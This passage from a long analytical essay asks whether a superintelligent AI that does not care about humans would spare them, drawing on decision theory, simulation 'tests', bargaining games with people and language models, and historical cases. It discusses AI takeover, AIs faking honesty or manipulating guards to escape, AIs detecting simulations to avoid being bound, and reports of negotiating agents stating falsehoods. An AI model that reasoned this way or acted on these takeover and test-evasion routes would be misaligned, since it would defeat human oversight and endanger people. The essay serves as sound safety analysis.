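Applied to a superintelligent AI that doesn't care about humans, the argument has four premises.

1. Stronger agents may control things that the AI cares about.
2. Some of them reason as it does, so if it spares weaker agents, they are more likely to do the same.
3. The AI has to choose between sparing weaker agents in general, including humans, and sparing none of them.
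4. What it can expect to gain from the stronger agents' restraint is worth more than what it gives up.

Therefore, it should spare humans.

Premise 1 depends on the AI's goal. An AI that wants paperclips anywhere in the universe has something to gain from distant agents, while one that cares only about its own reward signal may not. Premise 4 is easy to satisfy if humans need little. Suppose the AI leaves humans a millionth of its resources, and a distant agent with a thousand times as much would leave a millionth of its own for paperclips. The AI then gains overall if its restraint raises the probability of the other agent's restraint by more than one in a thousand. But nobody knows how to measure the correlation between an AI built on Earth and a distant agent, so it might be too weak to meet even this low threshold.

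Premise 3 is the weakest because the AI could instead spare only those weaker agents that themselves cooperate superrationally. Oesterheld accepts this exclusion, since an agent that cooperates superrationally knows that the rule will never be used against it. He warns against narrower rules. An AI that spared only agents above a certain level of power, for example, would have to expect stronger agents to set the level higher and exclude it too. This gives the AI a reason not to exclude humans for being weak, but it could still exclude them for failing to reason as it does.

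Some humans reason this way, but our treatment of weaker creatures gives little evidence that we act on it. Chakrabarti (2025), in an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity, admits that humans have often treated weaker forms of life badly, but points out that many people oppose factory farming. Even if humans qualified for help, they might not get it. Oesterheld thinks agents should pursue a weighted combination of all the cooperators' goals, and an AI might be able to do more for distant agents' goals by using the resources humans need.

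Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that powerful beings elsewhere may have established norms, and that it may be both right and prudent to build a superintelligence that follows them. But he thinks focusing only on the welfare of humans and other life on Earth may be unwise, so these norms might not put our survival first. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs want, how aliens reason, and whether their thinking converges.

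### Why Soares expects no deal

In 2022, Nate Soares argued that even an AI using a non-causal decision theory would not spare humans by default. His argument starts from Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing 1,000 dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take just that box. On the non-causal view, you can expect more money from taking only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. But if the million is there whatever you choose, you should take both boxes.

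Soares thinks humans who build a misaligned AI by mistake are like someone who has filled the box unconditionally, because they have given the AI its power regardless of what it will do later. In his view, the AI therefore has no more reason to cooperate with them than with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it.

Suppose humans instead keep an AI locked up and want to release it only if it will give them half the universe. Once released, an honest AI gets half and a traitor gets everything, so honesty is better for the AI only if humans are more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a traitor. If they can't tell the two apart, they release both equally often and the traitor does better. The AI could also try to look honest, or escape by manipulating its guards.

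Soares adds that anyone who understood an AI well enough to check such a deal could probably build an AI that helped humans without one. This is a strong objection to using trade as a substitute for alignment.

Humans need less insight into the AI if they ask for less. If they ask for only a millionth of the universe, honesty is worthwhile for the AI as long as it raises the chance of release by slightly more than one in a million. Soares considers a request for a single star system, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. Humans might have a better chance than that of reading the AI correctly, but he expects the AI to check later whether they did. If they had examined the wrong part of its code, it could be almost certain that their decision hadn't depended on its honesty. He is probably right about humans who were only guessing, but it is less clear what the AI would conclude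 about humans who had partly understood it.

Soares's main objection concerns deals with humans, so it leaves open that other agents might give an AI a reason to spare us. Suppose some agents will help an AI whatever it does, and the rest will help it only if it doesn't exploit these easy victims. With the neighbouring farmers' payoffs, cooperating with everyone brings the AI 3 from each agent, while exploiting the easy victims brings 5 from each of them and 1 from each of the others. Cooperating is therefore better if fewer than half of the agents are easy victims. Soares accepts that an AI would cooperate in a world like this, but he doubts that enough of the universe's wealth belongs to agents who would punish it for exploiting humans.

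He also thinks friendly aliens might buy scans of human brains from the AI and give the people in them somewhere to live. That would require the aliens to care about us, and it wouldn't stop the AI from killing us first.

### Rewards from a simulator

An AI might also spare humans because it thinks someone could be testing it in a simulation. Bostrom calls this *anthropic capture*. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide to part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that tries to behave as its simulators would want because it expects them to reward it. This can work even under causal decision theory, because if the AI is in a simulation, its behaviour causes the reward. The AI is uncertain only about whether it is in one.

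*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and develops it in reply to Soares. A civilization like ours that built an aligned superintelligence and spread through space could run many simulations of worlds like Earth in which a misaligned AI takes over. It would give ten real planets to any AI that left the simulated humans alive and free, and at best a computer to run on to any AI that harmed them. An AI that took over our own world couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations.

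Let y be the AI's probability that it is in such a test, B the reward for sparing humans, and L what it loses by sparing them if its world is real. Assume that it gains nothing of lasting value by exploiting simulated humans. Sparing them is worthwhile if

yB > (1 − y)L, which means that y > L/(L + B).

If the AI would lose one planet and could gain ten, y has to be above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If its world is real, the AI can still take the rest of the universe, so it risks only the planet it leaves to humans.

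However, leaving humans alive might also delay the AI's expansion into space. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach. The table shows how this delay changes the probability required.

| Loss from sparing humans, L | Reward, B | Probability of a test needed |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | Ten planets | 9% |
| One planet | 1,000 planets | 0.1% |
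| Three galaxies | Ten planets | Practically 100% |
| Three galaxies | Thirty galaxies | 9% |

Thirty galaxies would be only about one part in 500 million of the reachable universe, so a successful civilization could offer them and lose very little. A short delay might also matter less to an AI that needed time to plan before expanding.

An AI that only wanted to survive might agree to much more. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that cared about humans and would protect the old AI. He would give it a 50 per cent chance if it kept power but spared humans, and at most 25 per cent if it harmed them. Suppose the AI thinks it has an even chance of being in a test, and that it would certainly survive in the real world if it kept power. Harming humans then gives it at most a 62.5 per cent chance of survival, sparing them gives it 75 per cent, and handing over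 power gives it almost 100 per cent if it can trust its successor.

### Could an AI recognise a test?

Soares expects a superintelligent AI to know when it has reached the real world. Reality contains far more computing power than today's humans could put into a simulation, and it would be hard to fake the response of a global stock market to the AI's trades.

Matolcsi agrees that present-day humans couldn't fool such an AI, but his simulators would control many galaxies and could interfere with its senses or even its reasoning. Before the AI became intelligent enough to investigate, they would also require it to change its own code so that it could never harm humans. If it started testing whether its world was real, it would lose the reward.

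This leaves a narrow window in which the AI can take over the world and bind all its future versions but can't yet recognise the test. Matolcsi accepts that the AI might need to solve its own alignment problem to bind itself reliably. By then, it might already know whether it was in a simulation. Even if it spared humans later, many people could die in the takeover, because it wouldn't accept a much lower chance of winning in return for a few planets.

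### Simulators who want something else

Other simulators might reward the opposite behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises the possibility of an AI motivated by reward helping other AIs take over because it expects them to reward it afterwards. Similarly, an AI that had already won could simulate younger AIs and reward those that showed humans no mercy.

Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance it is in a test that gives it ten planets for sparing humans. If sparing them would lose it one planet in the real world, it expects to gain 1 planet and lose 0.9, so it spares them. Suppose it also sees a 5 per cent chance of a test that gives it ten planets for harming them. Sparing them still gains an expected 1 planet from the first test, but it gives up 0.5 from the second and 0.85 in the real world, so the AI does better by harming them. If the two tests were equally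 likely and offered the same reward, they would cancel out, however large the reward.

Soares asks why simulators would reward kindness to humans instead of, say, skill at making paperclips. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of a civilization like ours have a particular reason to simulate this moment in history. He also doubts that a victorious AI would offer more than they would, because many humans would give up several planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI that values all planets equally would not. This gives simulations that reward kindness some advantage, but only if successful civilizations are common enough to supply the resources for them.

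### How likely is a friendly test?

An AI that maximises expected value would care about the total reward, not the number of simulations, so it would treat a million tests offering ten planets each much like one test offering ten million. Its decision depends on how much successful civilizations give in total compared with what misaligned AIs give up. If humans succeed in one world in ten, misaligned AIs spare nine planets for every successful civilization, which must therefore give more than nine in return. If humans succeed in one world in a million, each successful civilization must give about a million planets, which is still a tiny share of a galaxy.

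Soares thinks the chance could be far lower. We may be unsure whether humans will align AI even though the outcome is already almost fixed, much as we can be unsure of a sum that has only one answer. If success required 75 independent coin tosses to go our way, there would be one successful world for roughly every 4 × 10²² failed ones. Its inhabitants couldn't trade for even one star for each failed world. Matolcsi replies that the relevant worlds include those that diverged from ours long ago, when chance could still change who was born and how well people prepared. Those worlds have a better chance of success, but their inhabitants may also have many more failed worlds to rescue and may care less about ours.

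Successful humans would also have to keep the promise after they were safe. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay compares this to a child promising to spend all his future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi replies that an adult might keep the promise if it cost him only one hundred-millionth of his money. Still, nothing we do today can force our descendants to keep the promise, which is another commitment problem.

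*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes tests in which the simulators alter even the apparent rules of logic, so that an AI wrongly believes it is the most powerful agent there could be. They would then reward it if it treated weaker agents kindly. The AI would have to give humans only a billionth of the universe, so if the reward were as large as everything it owned, a chance of slightly more than one in a billion of being in such a test would be enough to justify the gift. But the AI also needs to know whether such a test is more likely than one that rewards cruelty, which is hard to tell when the chance is that small.

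Developers might try to convince an AI that it is in a simulation instead of waiting for it to find evidence. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes teaching AIs that the world is a simulation for training humans, and that its creator may end it if humans come to harm. He bases this on research linking religious belief to less antisocial behaviour among people with psychopathic traits, and presents it as a hypothesis to test. The belief could restrain an AI that wanted to survive. But a more capable AI might work out that its developers had taught it the belief to protect themselves, and so have good reason to doubt it.

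## Experiments with people and language models in unequal games

Nobody can yet observe how a superintelligent AI would treat people, but the basic model also applies to ordinary players. If a strong agent takes because the weak one can't punish it, it should take more as the weak agent loses the power to retaliate. Economists and psychologists have tested this by paying people to play games with unequal power.

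### Giving with and without a veto

In the *dictator game*, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. In the *ultimatum game*, the other player can reject the division, and then neither gets anything.

If people cared only about money, the veto would be worth almost nothing. A responder who vetoes an offer of 1 dollar out of 100 loses a dollar, so the threat to veto isn't credible. By backward induction, the first player should keep almost all the money in both games.

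People give more than pure self-interest would predict. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the results of many experiments and found that 64 per cent of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3 per cent of the money. In ultimatum games, proposers offer about 40 per cent on average, and responders still reject about 16 per cent of offers. The average offer is therefore roughly 12 dollars in every 100 higher when the weaker player can veto it.

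The veto works because people will give up money to punish an insulting offer. Suppose a proposer dividing 100 dollars is sure that the responder would accept 40 but is considering offering 10. If accepted, the lower offer would leave the proposer with 90 dollars instead of 60, so it is worth making only if the chance of rejection is below one in three. *Why do People Veto?* (2000) tested vetoes of different strengths in an experiment. Proposers feared stronger vetoes more, but responders cared only about whether they had one.

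The dictator game is harder to reconcile with the power-asymmetry argument, because most dictators give something even though they have nothing to fear from the other player. An AI as generous as the average dictator would leave humans more than a quarter of everything, when a millionth might be enough for them to live on. But 36 per cent of dictators give nothing, and an AI could behave like them instead.

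Dictators' generosity also depends on whether they can take money from the other player as well as give it. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed Engel's data and confirmed most of his results, but he had found no significant effect from adding the option to take, and they found that it reduced giving by a sizeable amount. One explanation is that giving nothing is the meanest choice in the usual game but looks moderate when dictators can also take. If so, some dictators give to avoid looking greedy, and their gifts overstate how much they care about the other player. The strong agent in the basic model can always take.

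### When the strong player can take

The *power-to-take game* is closer to the basic model. In *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game*, Bosman and van Winden (2000) had 78 people in Amsterdam work at a computer task for half an hour, which earned most of them 15 guilders (about 7.50 dollars). The researchers then paired them, and one player in each pair claimed a percentage of the other's earnings. The other could respond only by destroying some or all of those earnings before the transfer, like the lettuce farmer ploughing his crop under. The taker's own earnings were safe.

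Takers claimed 58.5 per cent on average, and the most common claim was 70 per cent. Three of the 39 takers claimed nothing. Eight victims destroyed earnings, and seven of them destroyed everything or nearly everything. The table groups the individual results by how much the taker claimed.

| Share claimed | Pairs | Victims who destroyed earnings | Average share the taker actually got |
|---|---|---|---|
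| 0–60% | 14 | 0 | 32% |
| 65–67% | 6 | 0 | 65% |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 55% |
| 75–100% | 8 | 5 | 31% |

Takers who claimed about two-thirds did best, though with so few pairs the exact turning point is uncertain. There is reason to expect a turning point, because higher claims make retaliation cheaper for the victim. If the taker claims 70 per cent, a victim who destroys all 15 guilders loses 4.50 and costs the taker 10.50. If the taker claims 100 per cent, destroying everything costs the victim nothing. A strong agent therefore has reason to leave something to a victim that can destroy what the agent wants.

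Bosman and van Winden asked the victims how strongly they had felt each of eleven emotions, and found that irritation and contempt drove the destruction. A victim who cared only about money would never have destroyed anything at 70 per cent.

The game gives the weak agent more leverage than the basic model does, because until the transfer, the victim controls everything the taker wants. Humans might be able to wreck a power station before an AI seized it, but they couldn't destroy land or sunlight.

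### Resistance from easy to impossible

In *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, Gordon and Puurtinen (2025) tested the prediction most directly. They divided 256 students in Finland into groups of one proposer and three responders, who played together for 20 rounds. In each round, the proposer could keep up to 70 of 100 points, and the responders shared the rest equally.

From the third round, responders in most groups could resist. Each could put up to 10 points into a pot. The more they put in, the higher the chance, up to 95 per cent, that the proposer would lose everything they had kept that round. The responders kept their own shares, minus what they had put in. In the easy version, a small pot gave a good chance of success. In the hard version, resistance was likely to succeed only if all three responders put in the maximum. In the last version, responders couldn't resist.

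| Resistance | Groups | Points the proposer kept | Points each responder received | Rounds in which resistance succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 38% |
| Medium | 12 | 37.4 | 20.9 | 16% |
| Hard | 16 | 47.6 | 17.5 | 2% |
| Impossible | 16 | 48.8 | 17.1 | – |

As the basic model predicts, proposers kept more when resistance was harder. They adjusted as soon as they learned the rules, before anyone had resisted, so they were reacting to the threat itself. In the third round, they left responders an average of 67 points when resistance was easy and 49 when it was impossible.

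A weak threat of resistance did little to restrain proposers, who kept almost as much when resisting was hard as when they faced no resistance. In the hard version, responders also became more willing to accept low offers as the game went on. *Do Wealth Differences Affect Fairness Considerations?* reports a similar pattern in an ultimatum game between rich and poor players. Both began with some concern for fairness, but over time the rich became more selfish and the poor learned to tolerate it.

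The size of the effect is a problem for the basic model, though. Proposers whom nobody could resist kept 49 points, about twice an equal share, when they could have kept 70. They got nothing in return for the 21 points they gave up.

Having no power may be better than having a little. In the modified ultimatum game of *Less power or powerless?* (2008), offers fell as the recipients became weaker, then rose when they were completely powerless. Complete powerlessness made the players who divided the money feel responsible for the recipients. The recipients didn't expect this and preferred more power to less.

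Gordon and Puurtinen found no such rise when resistance became impossible, so the effect doesn't appear in every game. Where it does appear, it fits Hume's view that people would treat powerless creatures gently. It also suggests that experiments with people could mislead us about AI, because people may become kinder when their victims can no longer resist, while an agent that cares only about its own goal would take whatever they had left.

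### Rich and poor players who can fight

In these games, the rules fix how much the weak player can do. The economist Jack Hirshleifer instead modeled a conflict in which both sides choose how hard to fight. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into one pot, and the fighting determines how they share it.

The poorer side often does surprisingly well, which Hirshleifer called the *paradox of power*. Most of the pot comes from the richer side, so the pot hardly shrinks if the poorer side stops producing. The poorer side can therefore put nearly everything into fighting over what the richer side produces. How well this works depends on how decisive fighting is. In the "low" column below, each side's share of the pot equals its share of the total fighting effort. In the "high" column, shares depend on the fourth power of effort, so a side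 that fights twice as hard gets sixteen times as much. The figures show the equilibrium of a simple version of the model, with the richer side first.

| Starting resources | Final incomes, low decisiveness | Final incomes, high decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 75 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 32 and 9 |
| 99 and 1 | 81 and 9 | 95 and 0.8 |

When the two sides have 99 units and 1 unit and decisiveness is low, the poor side spends its single unit on fighting. The rich side does best by spending 9, which gives it nine-tenths of a pot of 90, or 81. If it spent 10, it would get a slightly larger share of a smaller pot and end up with 80.9.

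*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. Players' choices were much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to full cooperation, though players who kept the same partner moved somewhat towards cooperation. According to *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003), incomes in these experiments ended up less unequal than starting resources under some of the rules for conflict. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham and colleagues, 2008) adds that the richer side gains ground only when fighting is decisive enough.

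These results are a reason not to assume that the richer side always gains from a fight. But they are less reassuring for humans facing a superintelligence, which could probably make any conflict very decisive. The weak side in this model also does well because it can always win something by fighting, whereas in the basic model it can't.

In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) had players bargain with a fight as the alternative. When players made their own demands, conflict was more likely if their strengths were more unequal. When a mediator proposed the terms, the balance of power made no difference to how often they fought. In another experiment, two rivals for a prize could agree to toss a fair coin instead of fighting. This option reduced conflict even between very unequal rivals. Some strong players therefore accepted the coin toss, although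 in theory they should have refused it because they could expect more than half the prize's value from a fight.

In a similar conflict game, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that players also put considerably less effort into taking from each other when they met repeatedly. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after fighting a lot at the start. For peace to begin, one player first had to risk sending a signal that would leave them worse off if the other side didn't respond.

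Duffy and Kim tested the effect of a government instead. In each of 30 rounds, players in groups of ten chose whether to be producers or predators, and producers also chose how much time to spend on defence. Without a government, predators and producers coexisted, roughly as theory predicts. When an eleventh player set the level of defence for all the producers, predation almost disappeared. In the underlying model, this makes producers more than four times as well off, even though they spend most of their time on defence. But the eleventh player earned the same as a producer, and so had a strong incentive to protect the producers. A government of AIs might have no such incentive to protect humans.

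### Extortion in repeated dilemmas

In a repeated dilemma, a strong player can give a weak one reason to keep cooperating without ever treating it fairly. Suppose one of the two neighbouring farmers decides whether to help based on what both did the year before.

| What happened last year | Chance that this farmer helps |
|---|---|
| Both helped | 11/13 |
| Only this farmer helped | 1/2 |
| Only the neighbour helped | 7/26 |
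| Both stayed home | 0 |

This is an *extortionate strategy*. If the neighbour always helps, the extortioner averages about 3.73 a year in a long game and the neighbour about 1.91. Each would get 1 if both stayed home, so the extortioner gains three times as much as the neighbour over that baseline. Always helping is the best the neighbour can do against this rule, and refusing to help would leave both with 1.

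Theorists doubted that extortion would be common in practice, because a stubborn opponent of equal power could hold out until the extortioner gave up. In a laboratory experiment on repeated dilemmas, however, extortion emerged readily once the players differed in strategic power. This makes sense if the stronger player has better outside options (a higher v in the basic model), because it then loses less when cooperation stops.

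Extortion matters for AI because it can happen without open conflict and can leave the weaker agent better off than if cooperation stopped. An AI that still depended on people could therefore exploit them while they kept working for it, as in Mohseni's bargaining model.

### How language models play

Researchers have given many of the same games to language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and found that few behaved like people.

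| Game | What people do | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Offer 40% on average | One of twelve matched |
| Dictator | Give 28% on average | None matched |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate 20–50% of the time | All were either far more cooperative or never cooperated |

The models also differed from people in how they changed over time. In a *public-goods game*, players contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, and each gains by leaving the contributions to others. People usually start out fairly generous and contribute less when others don't match them. In a simple simulation of such people, contributions fell from 48 per cent of their money to 7 per cent. Of the eleven language models with complete results, only one reduced its contributions, while three ended where they began and seven increased theirs. Two models never paid to punish anyone.

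People's habit of withdrawing help is part of what makes it risky to exploit them. A generous model that keeps contributing whatever the others do might be kind as a strong agent, but as a weak agent it would be very easy to exploit, because a selfish partner would have no reason to hold back.

These games also appear in many textbooks, so a model may recognise one and give an answer it has learned. A generous split in a dictator game is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would do in a long task where it could quietly take something valuable. Some models never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so the results don't support the claim that language models are generally kinder than people.

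### When a stronger model bargains with a weaker one

A few researchers have made models of unequal ability bargain with each other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The buyer's model knew the retail price and its user's budget, and the seller's model knew the retail price and the wholesale cost. Each pair had up to 30 rounds to reach a deal.

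Zhu and colleagues measured the advantage of a better model by comparing the deals DeepSeek-R1 made with weaker models to the deals it made with a copy of itself. They used only the 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal.

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave each of 69 employees 100 dollars and a Claude agent to buy and sell belongings for them in an office marketplace. Nobody could intervene once trading began. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus versions, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars.

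An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. The table shows how much worse the price was for the side with the weaker model.

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Loss when the weaker model sells | Loss when the weaker model buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.1% | 2.1% |
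| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 12% |

A small change in price can cause a large change in profit. If a shop buys an item for 80 dollars and normally sells it for 100, cutting the price by 14 per cent reduces its profit from 20 dollars to 6.

The people with weaker agents in the office market hardly noticed their disadvantage. They gave their deals an average fairness rating of 4.06, compared with 4.05 for everyone else, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. People can't retaliate against a bad deal they haven't noticed, so an AI that exploited people through prices might face less resistance than one that openly stole from them.

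Judging by the published examples, the gains seem to have come mostly from ordinary bargaining, though neither experiment measured deception, so neither can rule it out. Opus asked 60 dollars for a lab-grown ruby and several interested buyers bid it up to 65, while Haiku asked 40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to 35. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, sellers often asked buyers for their budgets early on, and many buyers truthfully revealed them, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. The sellers used this information, and some of these buyers then paid more than the retail price.

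Weaker models also made mistakes that would have harmed their users against almost any opponent. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in about 12 per cent of cases, and as a seller it went below cost in about 8 per cent. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 were about 2 per cent as a buyer and 0.5 per cent as a seller.

Some agents in the office market said false things. One Claude agent talked about moving into a new home, and Anthropic thinks it was playing the part of a human. Another pleaded poverty while haggling over a bicycle because its user had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. But nothing suggests that falsehoods like these explain the difference in prices. Telling agents to bargain aggressively also made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher opening prices.

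Ability isn't always the main factor in how a negotiation turns out. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studied supply-chain contracts, found that more capable models achieved more of the possible gains from trade and were better at avoiding contracts that would leave them worse off. Capable negotiators can also increase the total to be divided. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), larger models weren't consistently better negotiators, but every model got worse results as a buyer when the seller had a monopoly. A buyer with no other supplier has a poor disagreement point, and the models' skill did not make up for it.

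### From small games to an agent nobody can punish

The experiments with people support the prediction that the strong side takes more as the weak side becomes less able to retaliate, though many people stop well short of taking everything. The bargaining experiments with language models instead measure how much a better negotiator gains under rules that both sides have to follow, since the weaker model could always refuse a deal. To test the basic model, researchers would have to let the stronger language model take the goods without agreement and vary how easily the weaker one could retaliate.

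In both kinds of experiment, the players' restraint may come from outside the game. People grow up among others who remember how they behave, and they bring habits from that life to a game with a stranger. Companies usually train language models to be helpful and fair, and the models bring what they learned to the game. These experiments therefore don't show what an agent without such habits or training would do.

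Being watched can also affect how people play. Bosman and van Winden arranged their game so that the experimenters couldn't see who had taken what. They cite earlier work in which this kind of secrecy made dictators greedier but made little difference in the ultimatum game. This would make sense if a dictator risks only their reputation with the experimenter, while a proposer already has to worry about a veto. Language models can't easily be given the same privacy, because researchers record what they write, and a model that recognises a test could behave well for that reason alone.

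Games with small stakes may exaggerate how much people would sacrifice, since someone who gives away a quarter of 10 dollars might not give away a quarter of a million. But a superintelligence could spare humans by giving up a much smaller share of its resources than these players did.

No experiment has yet used a strong player with nothing to fear. The Finnish proposers whose partners couldn't resist were still limited to 70 points, and they remained subject to university rules and the law. A company can also retrain or withdraw a language model that behaves badly. Researchers would have to give up their own power to punish the strong player, as well as taking away the victim's, and they can't do that safely.

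## What history and biology show about unequal partners

History has many strong agents that nobody could punish, and some partners in nature are far more unequal than any two players in a laboratory experiment. In the basic model, a strong agent has reason to hold back if it still needs the weak one, would suffer from a fight, or cares what happens to the weak one. The historical and biological cases can be sorted by the same three conditions.

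### Conquest and forced labour

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that compares the dangers of superintelligence with past disasters, describes many conquests. In one, Pizarro captured the Inca emperor and took control of an empire of millions with only a few hundred Spaniards. But a civil war and disease had already weakened the Incas, and Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of peoples who resented Aztec rule. Neither conqueror was as strong as the strong agent in the basic model, which can win alone. An AI that could exploit divisions among humans might likewise win before it was strong enough to win alone.

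What happened to conquered people depended partly on what the conquerors wanted. British settlers in Australia mainly wanted land, and they could use most of it without the Aboriginal people who lived there. The settlers seized it and devastated the Aboriginal population. The East India Company came to India to trade and ended up collecting taxes, so it needed Indian farmers to keep farming. Even so, it went on collecting land tax during the Bengal famine of 1770, which probably killed millions. The Company had also become much stronger since Indian rulers first let it trade, so they could no longer hold it to the original terms.

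Rivalry among European states did not protect Africans in the late nineteenth century. Those states divided up most of the continent by negotiating with each other. This is a reason to doubt that competition among several AIs would by itself keep humans safe.

Slaveholders in the Americas depended heavily on the people they enslaved. Enslaved workers could rarely refuse to work, so this dependence gave them little leverage. Ships carried about 12.5 million captives from Africa, and nearly 2 million of them died on the way. Planters in the Caribbean sugar colonies, who could buy replacements, worked many people to death.

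### States that held back

In 1637, a Manchu army forced the king of Korea to surrender. The Manchus took his sons hostage and demanded tribute, but they left him on the throne, and Korea kept its own government for more than two centuries. Ruling Korea directly would have required soldiers the Manchus wanted for their war against Ming China. The tribute was still exploitation, but the effort of governing Korea limited how much they took. An AI that could copy itself to create as many administrators as it liked would have less reason to stop at tribute.

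Liechtenstein has had no army since 1868, yet Switzerland and Austria leave it alone. They would gain little by taking it, and other countries would object. Kuwait had much more to take. Iraq invaded it in 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out the following year. Kuwait regained its independence because states stronger than Iraq had their own reasons to fight for it.

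India leaves North Sentinel Island alone, though it neither needs nor fears the islanders. The small group of hunter-gatherers who live there attack visitors, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary. India did not punish them, and it still bans outsiders from approaching. The island covers about 60 square kilometres, or one part in 55,000 of India's land, so even slight concern for the islanders is enough to protect them.

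The Great Andamanese, who lived on nearby islands, fared much worse. They numbered in the thousands when the British founded a penal colony there in 1858. A century later only about 20 were left, largely because of diseases the colonists brought. The British wanted the land for their colony and cared less about the people living on it.

### What happened to American horses

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by 88 per cent, from about 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960, according to *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007). Meanwhile, the number of tractors on farms rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954 (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

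Tractors did the work faster and for less money. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a study from the South in which replacing mules with tractors cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. Horses and mules remained most common in areas with small cotton and tobacco farms, where many farmers couldn't afford a tractor. Most farms that still used them in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days a year.

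This did not require hostility toward horses. Farmers bred fewer of them and sold many they no longer needed. In 1940, slaughterhouses turned about 6 per cent of the horses and mules leaving farms into animal food. By 1956 the figure was 49 per cent, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats.

People needed horses and mules for a long time, and there was little warning before their numbers fell. The number was still rising in 1915, seven years after Ford introduced the Model T. It then fell at an increasing rate as the machines that replaced them improved and spread. By Csorba's figures, the number on farms fell by 44 per cent in the twenty years to 1940, 46 per cent in the next ten, and 57 per cent in the eight after that.

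The horse population later recovered somewhat because people enjoyed riding and keeping horses. Kilby cites an industry estimate of 9.2 million in 2003, about a third of the 1915 figure for horses and mules, though the two counts are only roughly comparable because they used different methods. Affection can therefore preserve a population that has lost its economic use, though in this case at a much smaller size.

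Unlike humans today, horses owned nothing and didn't control how many foals were born. The comparison would fit humans better if AIs came to control the land, energy and food that people need to raise children.

### How unequal partners stay together in nature

Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a *mutualism*. Legumes such as peas and soybeans have one with soil bacteria called rhizobia, which live in nodules, small swellings on the plants' roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Converting nitrogen uses energy, so bacteria that took the food without supplying nitrogen might reproduce faster.

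Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, tested whether soybeans penalise root bacteria that fail to provide them with nitrogen. They replaced the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, so the bacteria had no nitrogen to provide. This cut the bacteria's reproductive success by about half, possibly because the plant supplied less oxygen to their nodules.

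How a plant treats a strain of bacteria also depends on which other strains are available. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, tested a strain that supplied about 30 per cent as much nitrogen as the best one. Peas penalised this strain when the best one was also present, but not when the only alternative supplied no nitrogen. When useless bacteria shared a nodule with good ones, the plants could not single them out, so they penalised the whole nodule.

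These penalties help keep the partnership stable, but the stronger partner imposes them. Humans dealing with a superintelligence would be in the position of the bacteria. Even productive bacteria stay in the nodule only until the plant has enough nitrogen. The nodule then breaks down, and the bacteria that have specialised in supplying nitrogen die.

Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. According to *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016), between 1,000 and 3,000 of the bacteria's genes disappeared or moved to the host cell's nucleus. The nucleus now holds the instructions for most of the proteins in mitochondria, so mitochondria can't live on their own.

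Mohseni argues that very unequal partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. The second reason seems incomplete. Farmers controlled the reproduction of horses and used that control to breed fewer of them. Control explains why the weaker partner can't leave or rebel, but the stronger partner still needs a reason to keep the weaker one.

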